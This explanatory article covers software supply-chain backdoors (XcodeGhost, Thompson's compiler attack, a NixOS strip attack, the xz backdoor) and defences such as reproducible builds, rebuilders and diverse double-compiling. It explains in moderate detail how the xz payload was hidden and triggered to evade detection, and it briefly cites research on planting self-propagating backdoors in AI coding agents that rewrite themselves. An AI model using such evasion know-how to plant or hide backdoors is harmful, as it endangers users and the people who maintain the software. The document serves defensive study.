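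XcodeGhost, which Chinese developers disclosed in September 2015, used a simpler method and reached a much larger audience. Xcode is Apple's tool for making iPhone apps. Its installer was nearly three gigabytes and downloads from Apple could be slow in China, so some developers used copies that a stranger had put on a file-sharing service. These copies contained an extra file of compiled code. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* (2015) explains that the attacker had also changed a setting of the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one executable, so that the linker added this file to every app built with them.

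The infected apps sent information about the user's device to the attacker's server. Palo Alto Networks' first analysis, *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, reported that at least two had passed Apple's review and gone on sale. The company found more than 39 infected apps in total, while two Chinese security teams reported 344 and 3,418, which it had not verified.

XcodeGhost cannot spread from an infected app to another copy of Xcode, and a developer could remove the malicious code by rebuilding the app with Apple's own version. The attack was also easier to detect than Thompson's, because checking Xcode's signature revealed the extra files and the changed linker setting appeared in every build log. It was not strictly a conditional backdoor, since it collected data whenever someone used the app.

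Both attacks confirm the second premise outside a laboratory, because developers compiled clean source into malicious executables. Neither is evidence for or against the third. No one has confirmed a case of criminals using a compiler backdoor that reproduces itself as Thompson's did, and Cox suggests this is because "there are far easier ways to mount a supply chain attack". The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, though, since a successful backdoor of this kind would be very hard to find.

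### When the compiler's source changes

Thompson's code depends on the exact wording of the compiler's source. If a programmer renamed the variable in `av[4] = "-P";`, or just added a space, the match would fail and the next compiler would be clean. Thompson largely avoided this problem by working on one version of one compiler, but a real attacker would have to deal with it. The code doesn't even work on the previous edition of Unix, because the preprocessor there handled only files that began with "#", and cc.c did not begin that way.

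Julien Malka and his co-authors write in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) that a large enough change to a compiler's source could stop the backdoor from spreading without exposing it. They add that few people have built or studied such attacks, so nobody knows how long one would last in practice. An attacker can make the backdoor more likely to last by matching lines that rarely change, but has to choose those lines in advance. A backdoor is even less certain to persist when a program doesn't produce its successor mechanically. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that a similar attack on AI coding agents that rewrite themselves depended partly on factors outside the attacker's control.

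Some early defences deliberately exploited this weakness. Wheeler cites Draper's 1984 proposal to write a "paraphrase" of the compiler, which does the same job with different code. The suspect compiler would not recognise the paraphrase, so it would compile it without inserting the backdoor, and the result could then compile the original source. McDermott suggested in 1988 that a compiler with fewer functions would also work. Wheeler objects that each user would have to repeat the procedure before using the compiler, and that an attacker could target the procedure instead.

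Malka and colleagues found a way for the attacker to avoid source code altogether. Thompson had said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, and Malka and colleagues chose strip, a small Linux tool that removes unneeded information, such as function names, from finished executables. NixOS, a Linux distribution, runs strip on nearly everything it builds. Strip is also one of about twenty ready-made programs that NixOS starts its builds from.

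The researchers replaced that first copy of strip with an infected one. During the build, the compiler makes a new strip from clean source, and the system then runs the old strip on it as a normal finishing step. The old copy adds the payload to the end of the new file and changes an entry in the file's header so that the payload runs before the program itself. The new strip then infects the next one in the same way. Every infected program checks its own name when it starts and infects other files only if it is called "strip".

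In their test, the attack survived the whole sequence, which produced a complete graphical installer without any failures. Almost every executable in the installer contained the payload, which for the demonstration only printed a message. The payload printed nothing during builds, so that it would not break tests that ran then. Rewriting strip's source would not have stopped the attack. It still depends on two patterns, the name "strip" and the standard layout of Linux executables, but these change much less often than a compiler's source code.

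## What a reproducible build shows

Anyone who doubts that an executable came from its published source can build the source again and compare the two files. This used to reveal little, because two untampered builds of the same source often produced different files. Debian developers began removing the causes of these differences in 2013, and developers of other distributions later joined them. Where they have succeeded, a mismatch is reason to suspect that someone tampered with the build, and a match is evidence that nobody did.

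### Same source, same bits

The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* page defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The environment includes the compiler and library versions, the configuration flags and settings such as the system language. According to the project's *What's in a build environment?*, a different compiler version may produce different bytes because compiler optimisations keep improving. The author or distributor decides which parts of the environment matter and which files count as artifacts, and build logs usually don't count. A rebuilder checks a build by comparing the hash of the rebuilt file with that of the original.

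This freedom to choose the environment allows some weak claims. At the project's 2025 summit, participants objected that a build can be reproducible for one person and not for another, and that reproducibility is less useful if it needs a very specific environment. According to the notes, Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, they agreed to separate the technical definition from the project's goals but did not agree on whether a build may fetch files over the network. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry by the industry security foundation OpenSSF, reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that someone independent has reproduced.

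### Signatures, hermetic builds and provenance

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file, but not how the file was made. This is why SolarWinds' backdoored product had a valid signature.

A hermetic build runs in a sealed environment that contains only the inputs declared in its instructions, usually with no network access. This removes many accidental differences between builds, but a hermetic build can still read the clock, and anyone who controls the machine can still change the result.

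A provenance statement is a record, usually signed, of the source, build service and process used to produce an artifact. SLSA's build levels set requirements for it. Level 1 requires the statement to exist, level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the signing key. None of these levels requires a reproducible build, although an early draft asked for one at a fourth level that later versions left out. The statement is the build service's claim, which a rebuild can test. If SolarWinds' build server had issued provenance, it would probably have listed the clean commit, because the intruders replaced a source file only during the build.

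Provenance can also lead a rebuild to the wrong source code when nobody has falsified it. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, rebuilt popular packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python. The provenance of freezegun 1.5.2 listed the commit that had started the release process, but the process then made another commit that raised the version number. A tool that relied on the provenance therefore built version 1.5.1.

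Many packages have no provenance. In October 2024, Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues examined 1,198 of the most widely used artifacts on Maven Central, the main Java registry, and found SLSA provenance for two (*Unlocking Reproducibility*, 2025). For 87 others, the developers had published the artifact before committing the matching code.

### Why honest builds differ

A build with the single instruction `printf $(date +%u) > stamp` writes the number of the current weekday to a file. On Monday the file contains the character 1, and its SHA-256 hash begins 6b86b273. On Tuesday it contains a 2, and the hash begins d4735e3a. The source is the same and neither file is malicious, but the hashes have no visible resemblance, so a rebuilder who compares them cannot tell a changed date from an added backdoor.

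The usual remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that holds a fixed time in seconds since the start of 1970. Packagers normally set it to the date of the last change to the source, and build tools that support it use this date instead of the clock. Suppose the value is 1767225600, the start of Thursday 1 January 2026 in Universal Time. If the instruction becomes `printf $(date -u -d @$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH +%u) > stamp`, the file contains a 4, for Thursday, no matter when anyone builds it, and its hash always begins with 4b227777.

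Other differences need other remedies:

| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File order | Two disks list the same folder in different orders | Sort the list before using it |
| Build path | The compiler records the name of the folder it ran in | Replace it with a fixed name |
| Parallelism | Tasks that run at the same time finish in a different order | Combine their results in a fixed order |
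| Locale | Language settings affect sorting and date formats | Use one setting for every build |
| Randomness | A tool generates a new identifier on each run | Derive the identifier from the source |

Some of these problems rarely appear on a developer's own machine, where the disk and settings stay the same. The Reproducible Builds project therefore maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately returns files in an unusual order. Another of its tools, diffoscope, unpacks two artifacts and shows where they differ. Debian volunteers keep a catalogue of known causes, and in July 2026 they added one for fonts that vary with the time zone, according to the project's report for that month.

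Build tools also write details about themselves into the software. In *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, Dietrich (2026) compared Java libraries on Maven Central with independent rebuilds by Google and Oracle. In one networking library, the only difference was that the developers' version string contained seven characters of the commit identifier and Google's contained ten. Another library recorded which version of the build tool had compiled it. When Dietrich built a text-template library ten times, a code generator wrote parts of the program in a different order from one build to the next. A reviewer cannot find this generated code in the repository because it is created during the build.

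### From a match to a safe installation

If an independent rebuild gives exactly the file that users download, then the file contains nothing that the source, environment and instructions do not produce. This protects a user from a backdoor added during the build only if five premises hold:

1. The rebuilders start from the source that reviewers read.
2. They are independent, so an intruder on the original build machine does not also control theirs.
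3. Their compilers and other tools are clean.
4. Someone compares their results with the file that users download.
5. A mismatch prevents installation.

It can be hard to find the source code that matches a published package. Developers usually mark a release in the repository with a tag, a label that points to a commit, but they can move it later. Dietrich found that the tag for one version of Apache Commons Text points to a change that the published package doesn't contain. *VCAligner*, another study in the July report, found that matching by tag failed for 15% of 2,984 Python packages. Even a correct tag is not enough if the project builds from a release archive with files that are missing from the repository, as happened with xz. A match also doesn't make malicious source safe, as stated in the documentation of *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, a tool for checking packages before installation.

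Independence depends on who runs the machines and who has access to them. According to the Reproducible Builds report for June 2026, DevGuard, a security project, builds its software on both GitHub and a German government platform and compares the hashes. An intruder would have to break into both. Two servers that share an administrator's password offer much less protection, even if they are in different countries.

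Rebuilders normally install the same version of the compiler as the original builder, since a different one could change the bytes. If that compiler is infected, every honest rebuilder gets the same infected artifact. The infected copy of strip that Malka and colleagues planted in NixOS would also pass the comparison if all rebuilders started from it. Muto and Suzaki's *Attestable Build Chain*, also in the June report, proposes to record which files a build opens, so that outsiders can check whether it used the intended tools. But this record doesn't show that the intended tools are clean. Checking that takes a second compiler or a build from a much smaller starting point.

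### Would a rebuild have caught SolarWinds?

*What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites SolarWinds as evidence that tampering during a build is a real danger. In that attack, the intruders' program replaced one source file with a backdoored copy only while the build server compiled Orion. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the program identified Orion builds by reading the build tool's command line.

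A second server without the intruders' program would have compiled the original file and produced a library without the backdoor's code. The two libraries' hashes would therefore have differed before SolarWinds signed anything. Nobody ran this comparison at the time, but the expected result follows from how the program worked.

Detecting the backdoor this way depends on rebuilding on a server the intruders have not compromised. A rebuild on the same server would have contained the same backdoor and matched the original. The intruders might also have compromised a second server on the same network.

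The build also had to be reproducible. Unless a developer asks for deterministic output, Microsoft's C# compiler adds a timestamp and a random identifier to each file. Two clean builds would then have had different hashes too, and an engineer used to such mismatches might have ignored this one. Orion is also proprietary, so only SolarWinds, or someone it had given the source to, could have made the comparison.

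### How much software is reproducible

In Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible. Fixes to a few common packaging tools raised this to 67% by January 2014, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In June 2026 a Reproducible Builds status page showed 95.4% for forky, the Debian release now in preparation, on ordinary 64-bit PCs. The equivalent page for trixie, the previous release, showed 96.9% in September 2025. The lower figure for forky doesn't necessarily mean that individual packages have become less reproducible, since the two releases contain different software.

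These percentages come from a stress test that builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild Debian's distributed packages in the environment recorded at the original build. According to It's FOSS, by May 2026 it had reproduced 98.29% of forky's architecture-independent packages (those that are the same for every type of processor), with 23,731 successes and 414 failures.

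*Reproducible builds in language package managers* calls reproduce.debian.net the stricter test, while Paul Gevers of Debian's release team notes that some people call it the easy one. The stress test is harder to pass because it varies more conditions. But a package can pass the stress test even if Debian's own build server is compromised, since the test never checks the file that server produced. Gevers argues that reproduce.debian.net is the test that matters to users, and for detecting backdoors he is clearly right.

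The largest academic measurements concern Nix, the package collection behind NixOS. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt over 700,000 packages for a study published in 2025, and build dates caused a significant share of the failures to reproduce. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) gives a reproducibility rate of over 90% across more than 80,000 packages. A longer report by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann gives a rate of up to 93% in 2024 and much lower rates in earlier years. Nix already specified the build environment exactly in those years, so the improvement must also have come from fixes to individual packages.

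Fedora has moved more slowly. It postponed until version 44 a rule that packages should be reproducible, according to a draft of the Reproducible Builds report for September 2025.

Reproducibility rates are far lower in the registries where developers publish their own packages. Dietrich and White selected 10,449 popular PyPI releases written purely in Python, which should be easy to reproduce because they need no code compiled for a particular processor. They tried to rebuild the releases with two tools, Oracle's Macaron and OSS Rebuild, which Google introduced in 2025. Macaron built 68% of the releases and OSS Rebuild built 57%, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of those builds, respectively, were identical to the published package. For either tool, that is about one in ten of all the releases studied.

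Java projects have similar problems. Hassanshahi and colleagues cite a test of 100 Maven packages whose developers had set a fixed timestamp, a sign that they were trying to make their builds reproducible. Forty-four of the packages failed to build. Builds that succeed can come close to matching the original, however. In Dietrich's comparison with Google's and Oracle's rebuilds, about 13% of 265,690 pairs of compiled Java files differed.

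A distribution chooses its own build tools, records their versions and can fix a package whose builds differ, while a registry mostly accepts what developers upload from their own machines. Cannon, a Python developer, wrote in August 2026 that PyPI still has no defined way to make builds reproducible, but he thinks it could get one without extra work for package publishers.

A build that was once reproducible may not stay that way. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, tests whether each app is reproducible when it publishes it. Nanni, Malka and colleagues later retried 18,904 versions that had passed, according to the July 2026 report. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those builds matched the published app, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. An investigator who suspects an old release may therefore be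 unable to check it by rebuilding it.

### From reproducible to checked

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) wrote in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that users benefit from reproducible builds only if independent parties rebuild the software and package managers act on the results. They knew of very few such rebuilders, and of no package manager or app store that used the rebuilders' findings.

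kpcyrd's *rebuilderd* describes a program that watches a distribution's package repository, rebuilds the packages that appear there and records whether the results match the published packages. Arch Linux and reproduce.debian.net use it, and since July 2026 it has also covered OpenWrt, a system for home routers. Lila does similar work for Nix with many contributors. Whenever a participant builds a package, Lila sends a signed hash of the result to a central database, which had collected over 150,000 reports by early 2026. These services report mismatches to maintainers but don't stop anyone from installing the package.

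Debian took that further step on 9 May 2026. New packages normally enter its "unstable" branch and later move to "testing", which becomes the next release. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that the software controlling this move now blocks any new package that reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce, and any existing package that has stopped being reproducible. A maintainer can ask for an exception. A SolarWinds-style change to a reproducible package should therefore not reach the next release, although users of unstable would already have received it.

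Packages that were unreproducible before the rule can stay in testing. There are few of them, but an attacker who knows about the check has good reason to target them, because people already expect their builds not to match. Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, expects it to take "a few more years" before all 42,000 source packages in a Debian release are reproducible on all eight processor types.

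Users can also enforce the check on their own machines. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) announces an experimental tool that works with apt, Debian's package installer. Users list the rebuilders they trust and decide how many must confirm a package. A demonstration from June 2026 requests a signed confirmation of every download from two rebuilders, and blocks the installation of a program if any of its dependencies lacks one.

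That last rule is hard to satisfy. If 98.29% of packages were reproducible and the failures fell at random, an installation that needed 40 packages would succeed only about half the time. In practice, basic packages are reproducible more often than average, and in June 2026 kpcyrd noticed that every package in a minimal Debian unstable system had become reproducible. The tool also reduces privacy, because the rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in. Its first version did not support Arch's package manager.

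By June 2026, IzzyOnDroid, a repository of open-source Android apps, had reproducible builds for two thirds of its apps. Users of Neo Store, one of the programs that install these apps, can now limit it to the ones with reproducible builds.

### Identical or equivalent

According to notes from the Reproducible Builds project's first discussion of its definition, participants agreed that checking should need "no specialized comparator", only a plain checksum. A comparison program that ignores some differences gives users one more thing to trust, and an attacker can look for changes that it overlooks. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi add that a single changed bit can be enough for an attack, and that users cannot tell a harmless mismatch from a malicious one.

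Dietrich and White accept the principle but think it fails in practice on PyPI. An alarm for every package that isn't identical would go off for more than four in five rebuilds. Engineers would soon stop reading the alarms, and a real attack could go unnoticed among them. The strict rule is that equal sources must give equal artifacts:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

The tool daleq4py requires only that the two artifacts be equivalent. It converts each package into a normalised description, norm(p), and treats p₁ and p₂ as equivalent if norm(p₁) = norm(p₂). The description leaves out comments and formatting in Python code, the type of line ending, the location of the licence file, and the name and version of any well-known build tool. The tool records which rule removed each detail, so a reviewer can check the decision.

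The rules are meant to ensure that packages that pass the equivalence test always behave identically. Some packages that behave identically will still fail, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing.

| Stage | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Built successfully | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the published package | 1,092 | 1,131 |
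| Source confirmed to match | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Source matches and packages are equivalent | 3,588 | 4,374 |

Normalisation thus confirms three to four times as many packages as comparing hashes does. It still leaves 2,372 of Macaron's source-matched rebuilds and 1,167 of OSS Rebuild's for a person to examine, though further rules could reduce these numbers.

The method's safety depends on its rules, which Dietrich and White checked by careful reading rather than formal proof. They anticipated one attack, in which a package contains fake entries that imitate the tool's own labels. The tool renames such entries and prints a warning. Ignoring comments carries a small risk, because a Python program can read its own source file and act on the comments. An intruder on the build machine could exploit this only if the clean program already acted on its own comments, which is rare.

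Debian can require identical files because it can fix a package and rebuild it before release. Nobody can change how developers built packages that have been on PyPI for years, so for most of those packages only a normalised comparison has a chance of succeeding.

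## The xz backdoor and the gap between repository and release archive

The rule Debian adopted in May 2026 compares a package with a rebuild from the same source archive. The backdoored version of XZ Utils that reached Debian in 2024 would probably have passed this check, because the backdoor was in the archive. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that many other programs use. One of its two maintainers published two release archives, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, that added a backdoor to liblzma for running commands on other people's servers. Most of the malicious code was also in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the lines that activated it were only in the archives.

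### Two years of useful patches

The attacker used the name Jia Tan. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first patch to October 2021, when Lasse Collin was maintaining xz alone and unpaid. That patch and the ones that followed were harmless. The second patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

In spring 2022, complaints that Collin was too slow began appearing on the project's mailing list under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens suggested that he hand over part of the project. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes, since many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online.

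By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Some of Jia Tan's next steps look like preparation for the backdoor. That same month, Jia Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes open-source software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. In June, Hans Jansen, who is otherwise unknown, contributed code that used "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts. In July Jia Tan turned ifunc off in OSS-Fuzz's builds, saying it conflicted with a memory checker. Cox allows that the ifunc changes could have been innocent on their own, but the backdoor later depended on that feature.

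### A build script and two test files

Release archives of C programs often contain files that the repository lacks. Many projects use a set of tools called Autotools to generate a long script, `configure`, that adapts the build to the user's machine. Maintainers usually run Autotools themselves and include the output in the archive.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added compressed files to xz's test folder. A compression library needs odd and damaged samples to test itself on, and the folder's README had long explained that people had made many of them by hand. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, with an altered copy of a standard Autotools file, `build-to-host.m4`, in the archive. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows what happened when someone built xz from it:

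1. The altered file searched the source folders for a certain pattern of characters and found it in the test file `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`.
2. It swapped tabs with spaces and underscores with hyphens throughout that file. This repaired the supposedly corrupt data, which decompressed into a short script.
3. The short script decompressed a second test file and alternately discarded 1,024 bytes and kept 2,048. A simple substitution cipher and another decompression turned the result into a longer script.
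4. The longer script edited the build instructions so that the build added a ready-made file of machine code, also hidden in the test data, to liblzma.

Version 5.6.1 could also load more scripts from any new test file that contained the right markers. The attacker had already replaced the original test files once to fix a bug, and adding a file would have attracted less attention than changing one.

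### From a compression library to the SSH server

Most Linux servers accept remote logins through OpenSSH's sshd, which does not itself use liblzma. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, which manages background services. The modification adds the libsystemd library, which at the time loaded liblzma.

Loading the library was enough to start the backdoor. An ifunc function runs while a program is starting, before the system locks the table of addresses the program uses to call functions in other libraries. Freund's disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), showed that the malicious code redirected one entry before the table was locked. That entry was for `RSA_public_decrypt`, which sshd calls to check a signature when someone logs in with a cryptographic key.

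Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, summarised the next step from other people's early analysis. The attacker sends sshd a certificate containing a specially made public key, with an encrypted message hidden in its digits. The redirected function decrypts the message and checks its signature against a fixed Ed448 public key, which Securelist found hidden in the backdoor's machine code. If the signature is valid, the function runs the command in the message before anyone has logged in.

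Only the holder of the matching private key could produce that signature. It also covered the key that identifies the server, so a message recorded on one server would not work on another. If anything failed to match, sshd carried on normally. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for infected servers unless the backdoor had a bug.

The attack therefore had conditions at three points:

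| Point | What the backdoor required | Result if a condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Building liblzma | 64-bit x86 Linux, the GCC compiler, the GNU linker, ifunc support, and signs of a Debian or RPM package build | A clean library |
| Starting a program | The program is `/usr/sbin/sshd`, with a language setting but no terminal or debugging settings | No redirection |
| Logging in | A command signed with the attacker's private key | A normal login |

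RPM is the package format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to hinder investigators. Someone who downloaded the archive and built it by hand would have got a clean library.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that SSH logins on Debian's unstable branch used a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807, because the backdoor searched through tables of function names in memory each time sshd started. Even printing sshd's help text took about half a second, but only a hundredth of a second when Freund set a terminal variable that kept the backdoor inactive.

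The attacker was short of time. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, a change that would probably have defeated the attack. Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat systems on 4 March, and the systemd project accepted the change the next day. On 9 March Jia Tan published version 5.6.1 with a fix for the errors. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt the new version, and Debian did so two days later. Freund alerted Debian's security team on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

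By then the backdoor had reached several testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that developers had apparently caught it before anyone used it. Debian stopped its package builds and reinstalled the build machines from its stable release, in case the malicious code had spread to them.

### What the existing checks would have shown

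A signature check would not have detected the backdoor. According to Collin's statement *xz backdoor* (2024), Jia Tan, an authorised maintainer, had created and signed both archives.

Reviewers of the repository could have seen the test files but not the script that unpacked them. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen audited the package in autumn 2025 for *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. He thought another xz developer might have become suspicious because Jia Tan had added test data without any test code. But Collin, who reviewed the commits one by one for Tukaani, the project behind xz, points out that an existing test automatically picks up every file in the test files' folder, so the missing test code was a weak clue. Another commit made Git ignore `build-to-host.m4`, which Collin still considers correct because Autotools generates the file. He left the malicious test files in the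 repository's history because they are harmless without the script.

Kekäläinen doubts that comparing the archive with the repository line by line would have helped a packager, because even a clean xz archive differs from the repository by tens of thousands of lines. In version 5.8.1, the generated `configure` script alone has 26,434 lines, and the archive also contains a legitimate `build-to-host.m4`. The only oddity he could find in the malicious copy of that file was its serial number, which was 30 when genuine copies were at 3 or 5. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), mjg59 called the difference between repository and archive the only red flag, and one "that's largely expected".

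An independent rebuild would have matched the backdoored package and so failed to expose it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Debian's rebuilders recreate the original build environment, so they would also have passed the backdoor's check for a package build. A rebuilder who ran the build outside Debian's packaging system might have got a clean library that didn't match the distributed one.

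Fuzzing had little chance of finding the xz backdoor, because services that test each commit build from the repository, where nothing activated the payload. Even with the backdoored library, a fuzzer would have had to run it inside sshd and then produce a valid signature, which is practically impossible by guessing. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that fuzzing can still help expose code like this, because fuzzing services report which lines they never run. They suggest this may be why the attackers disabled fuzzing for xz, although Jia Tan switched off ifunc support in the fuzzing builds, not fuzzing itself. Kokkonis and colleagues did not test their own tool on the xz backdoor.

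*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running the phases of a build in separate sandboxes, and shows that this keeps the xz payload out of liblzma even if nobody suspects an attack. The backdoor could only get into the library through the test files, which the build has no reason to read while compiling the library.

### Building from both sources

A year after the attack, Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposed a way to test a release archive without reading the generated files. If they are honest, they should make no difference to the finished program. The distribution therefore builds xz twice:

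1. It builds xz from the maintainer's archive, as it does now.
2. It downloads the snapshot that GitHub automatically makes from the repository for the same version, generates the `configure` script itself, and builds xz again.
3. It compares the two copies of liblzma and stops the release if they differ by a single bit.

NixOS has to build xz early to unpack other packages that arrive as .xz files, and it cannot build this first copy from the repository. Building from the repository requires autoconf, the part of Autotools that generates `configure`, and in NixOS autoconf depends on xz. The maintainer's archive avoids this circular dependency because it already contains the script, as Malka clarified in the NixOS forum's discussion of his post. His second build runs later, when autoconf is available. Participants in another forum thread, *Reconsider reusing upstream tarballs*, describe the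 same approach of using the archive first and checking it once the tools exist.

The circular dependency between xz and autoconf may be avoidable. In an LWN discussion of the proposal, epa (2025, *A smaller, more trustable tarball*) suggested that projects publish a minimal archive without tests or documentation, which would be easier to audit. Others replied that autoconf needs xz only for its own tests, and that xz can also be built with CMake, which does not need autoconf.

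Malka compared the library built from the release archive with the one built from the repository. The two were identical in a recent, clean state of NixOS's package collection. They were also identical in the version that contained the backdoored xz, because NixOS doesn't build Debian or RPM packages, so the backdoor's packaging condition failed and the library was clean. The libraries differed once he set the variable that marks an RPM build. The one from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210, and the extra functions included `_get_cpuid`, the backdoor's entry point.

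So running the check on NixOS in March 2024 would not have exposed the attack. Debian's and Fedora's own builds met the backdoor's trigger condition, so the same comparison there would probably have caught it before release. Each distribution has to run the check in its real build environment, because an attacker can write a script that stays inactive everywhere else.

The package must also build reproducibly, or harmless differences between builds will hide malicious ones. Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS build environment at 17 points between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. At 12 of those points, one or two other packages were not reproducible, including the compiler GCC until 2021. Finally, the first xz must not be able to tamper with the second build. Malka considers such an attack, similar to Thompson's compiler attack, possible in theory but extremely complex.

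### An attacker who uses only the repository

If Jia Tan had also committed the altered build script, both of Malka's builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. On the day of the disclosure, mdeslaur (2024) argued in *A backdoor in xz* that nobody would have noticed the code in the repository either, and that the mismatch between the repository and the release archive had made it easy to spot. In reply, epa guessed that the attacker had avoided the repository because a commit would be more visible.

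The xz repository partly supports mdeslaur's view. The malicious test files were in it for five weeks, and nobody objected. Jia Tan also sabotaged xz's support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, by adding a full stop to a small test program in the build instructions. The test program no longer compiled, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. That change was in plain text, in a commit that has Collin's name on it.

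The altered build script would have been harder to pass off as legitimate in xz's repository, because the repository doesn't normally contain that file and the commit would have shown its contents, author and date. Comparing a build from the repository with one from the release archive forces an attacker to take that risk. Somebody still has to read the commit, and reviewers miss much simpler changes than this.

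### Rebuilding the archive

Another approach is to check the archive itself. In Simon Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), each release has a recipe for generating its archive from the repository. An automated service runs the recipe and compares the result with the published file. This is stricter than Malka's method and would have exposed the altered `build-to-host.m4` on any system, including NixOS, even if the script had no effect there.

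Josefsson reproduced the archives of five releases: Libtasn1 4.20.0, InetUtils 2.6, Libidn2 2.3.8, Libidn 1.43 and GNU SASL 2.2.2. He had published all five himself and had used Guix, a system that can recreate old software environments, to prepare them with this check in mind.

Josefsson had less success reproducing other people's releases. For xz 5.8.1, he first had to guess which tools Collin had used. A version label in the archive seemed to point to Arch Linux, but Arch had since moved to a newer version of one of the other tools. He gave up, no longer certain that Collin had used Arch. He also did not finish reproducing GNU Shepherd 1.0.4. Even after the attack, an experienced developer could not confirm where a clean xz archive had come from, though neither failure is evidence of tampering. The method works best when maintainers record their tools before a release, as Josefsson did.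 According to Malka, PostgreSQL, Freund's own project, has made its archives reproducible.

### What has changed since

Some projects immediately stopped using the maintainer's archive. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024, and the Haiku operating system did the same two days later. Collin released clean versions of xz in May and removed ifunc support. He also decided to leave ready-made programming documentation out of future archives, partly to reduce the number of generated files. Malka submitted his comparison to the NixOS package collection as a proof of concept and proposed extending it to other packages in the early stage of the build.

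Debian's reproducibility rule has not closed the gap between repository and release archive. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* examined about 61 packages that popular server programs depend on, and only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository. Kekäläinen found in autumn 2025 that 93% of Debian's source packages were on its Git server, but Debian did not require this, and important packages such as Bash were missing. He knew of no Debian system that checked whether the source archives in its packages came from the original projects, and he had seen maintainers make such archives by hand.

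The rule Gevers announced does not require anyone to compare the archive inside a source package with the project's repository, so a maintainer could still hide a build script in the archive and satisfy the rule.

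## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Rebuilding a compiler from its published source does not expose Thompson's backdoor, because the infected compiler reproduces itself. An infected compiler also passes a similar check that many compiler developers run to find bugs, in which they compile the compiler with itself twice and expect identical files.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays an unconfirmed story about this problem from a programmer named Mike Stute. Stute spent 15 days on a misbehaving program before he traced its hidden messages to the compiler. His team recompiled the compiler from source, but the messages came back because a former graduate student had altered the compiler to infect any new compiler built with it.

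The rebuild fails to detect the backdoor because it uses the suspect compiler. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) adds a second, unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short online post in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it, formally proved it and gave the first public demonstrations. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, contains his fullest account.

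### Two compilations and a comparison

Let c(s, b) stand for the executable that compiler b produces from source s. The suspect executable is cA, and its published source is sA. The compiler that its developers used to build it is called its parent, and the parent's source is sP. The parent is often an earlier version. If the developers compiled the new version with itself before releasing it, sP and sA are the same. The second compiler, which the tester trusts, is cT. The tester computes

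stage1 = c(sP, cT)

stage2 = c(sA, stage1)

and checks whether stage2 and cA are identical, bit for bit.

DDC doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same code, and they rarely do. Wheeler finds that people keep raising this as an objection, claiming that the code never matches. If two C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2+2, the executables will almost certainly differ, but both must print 4.

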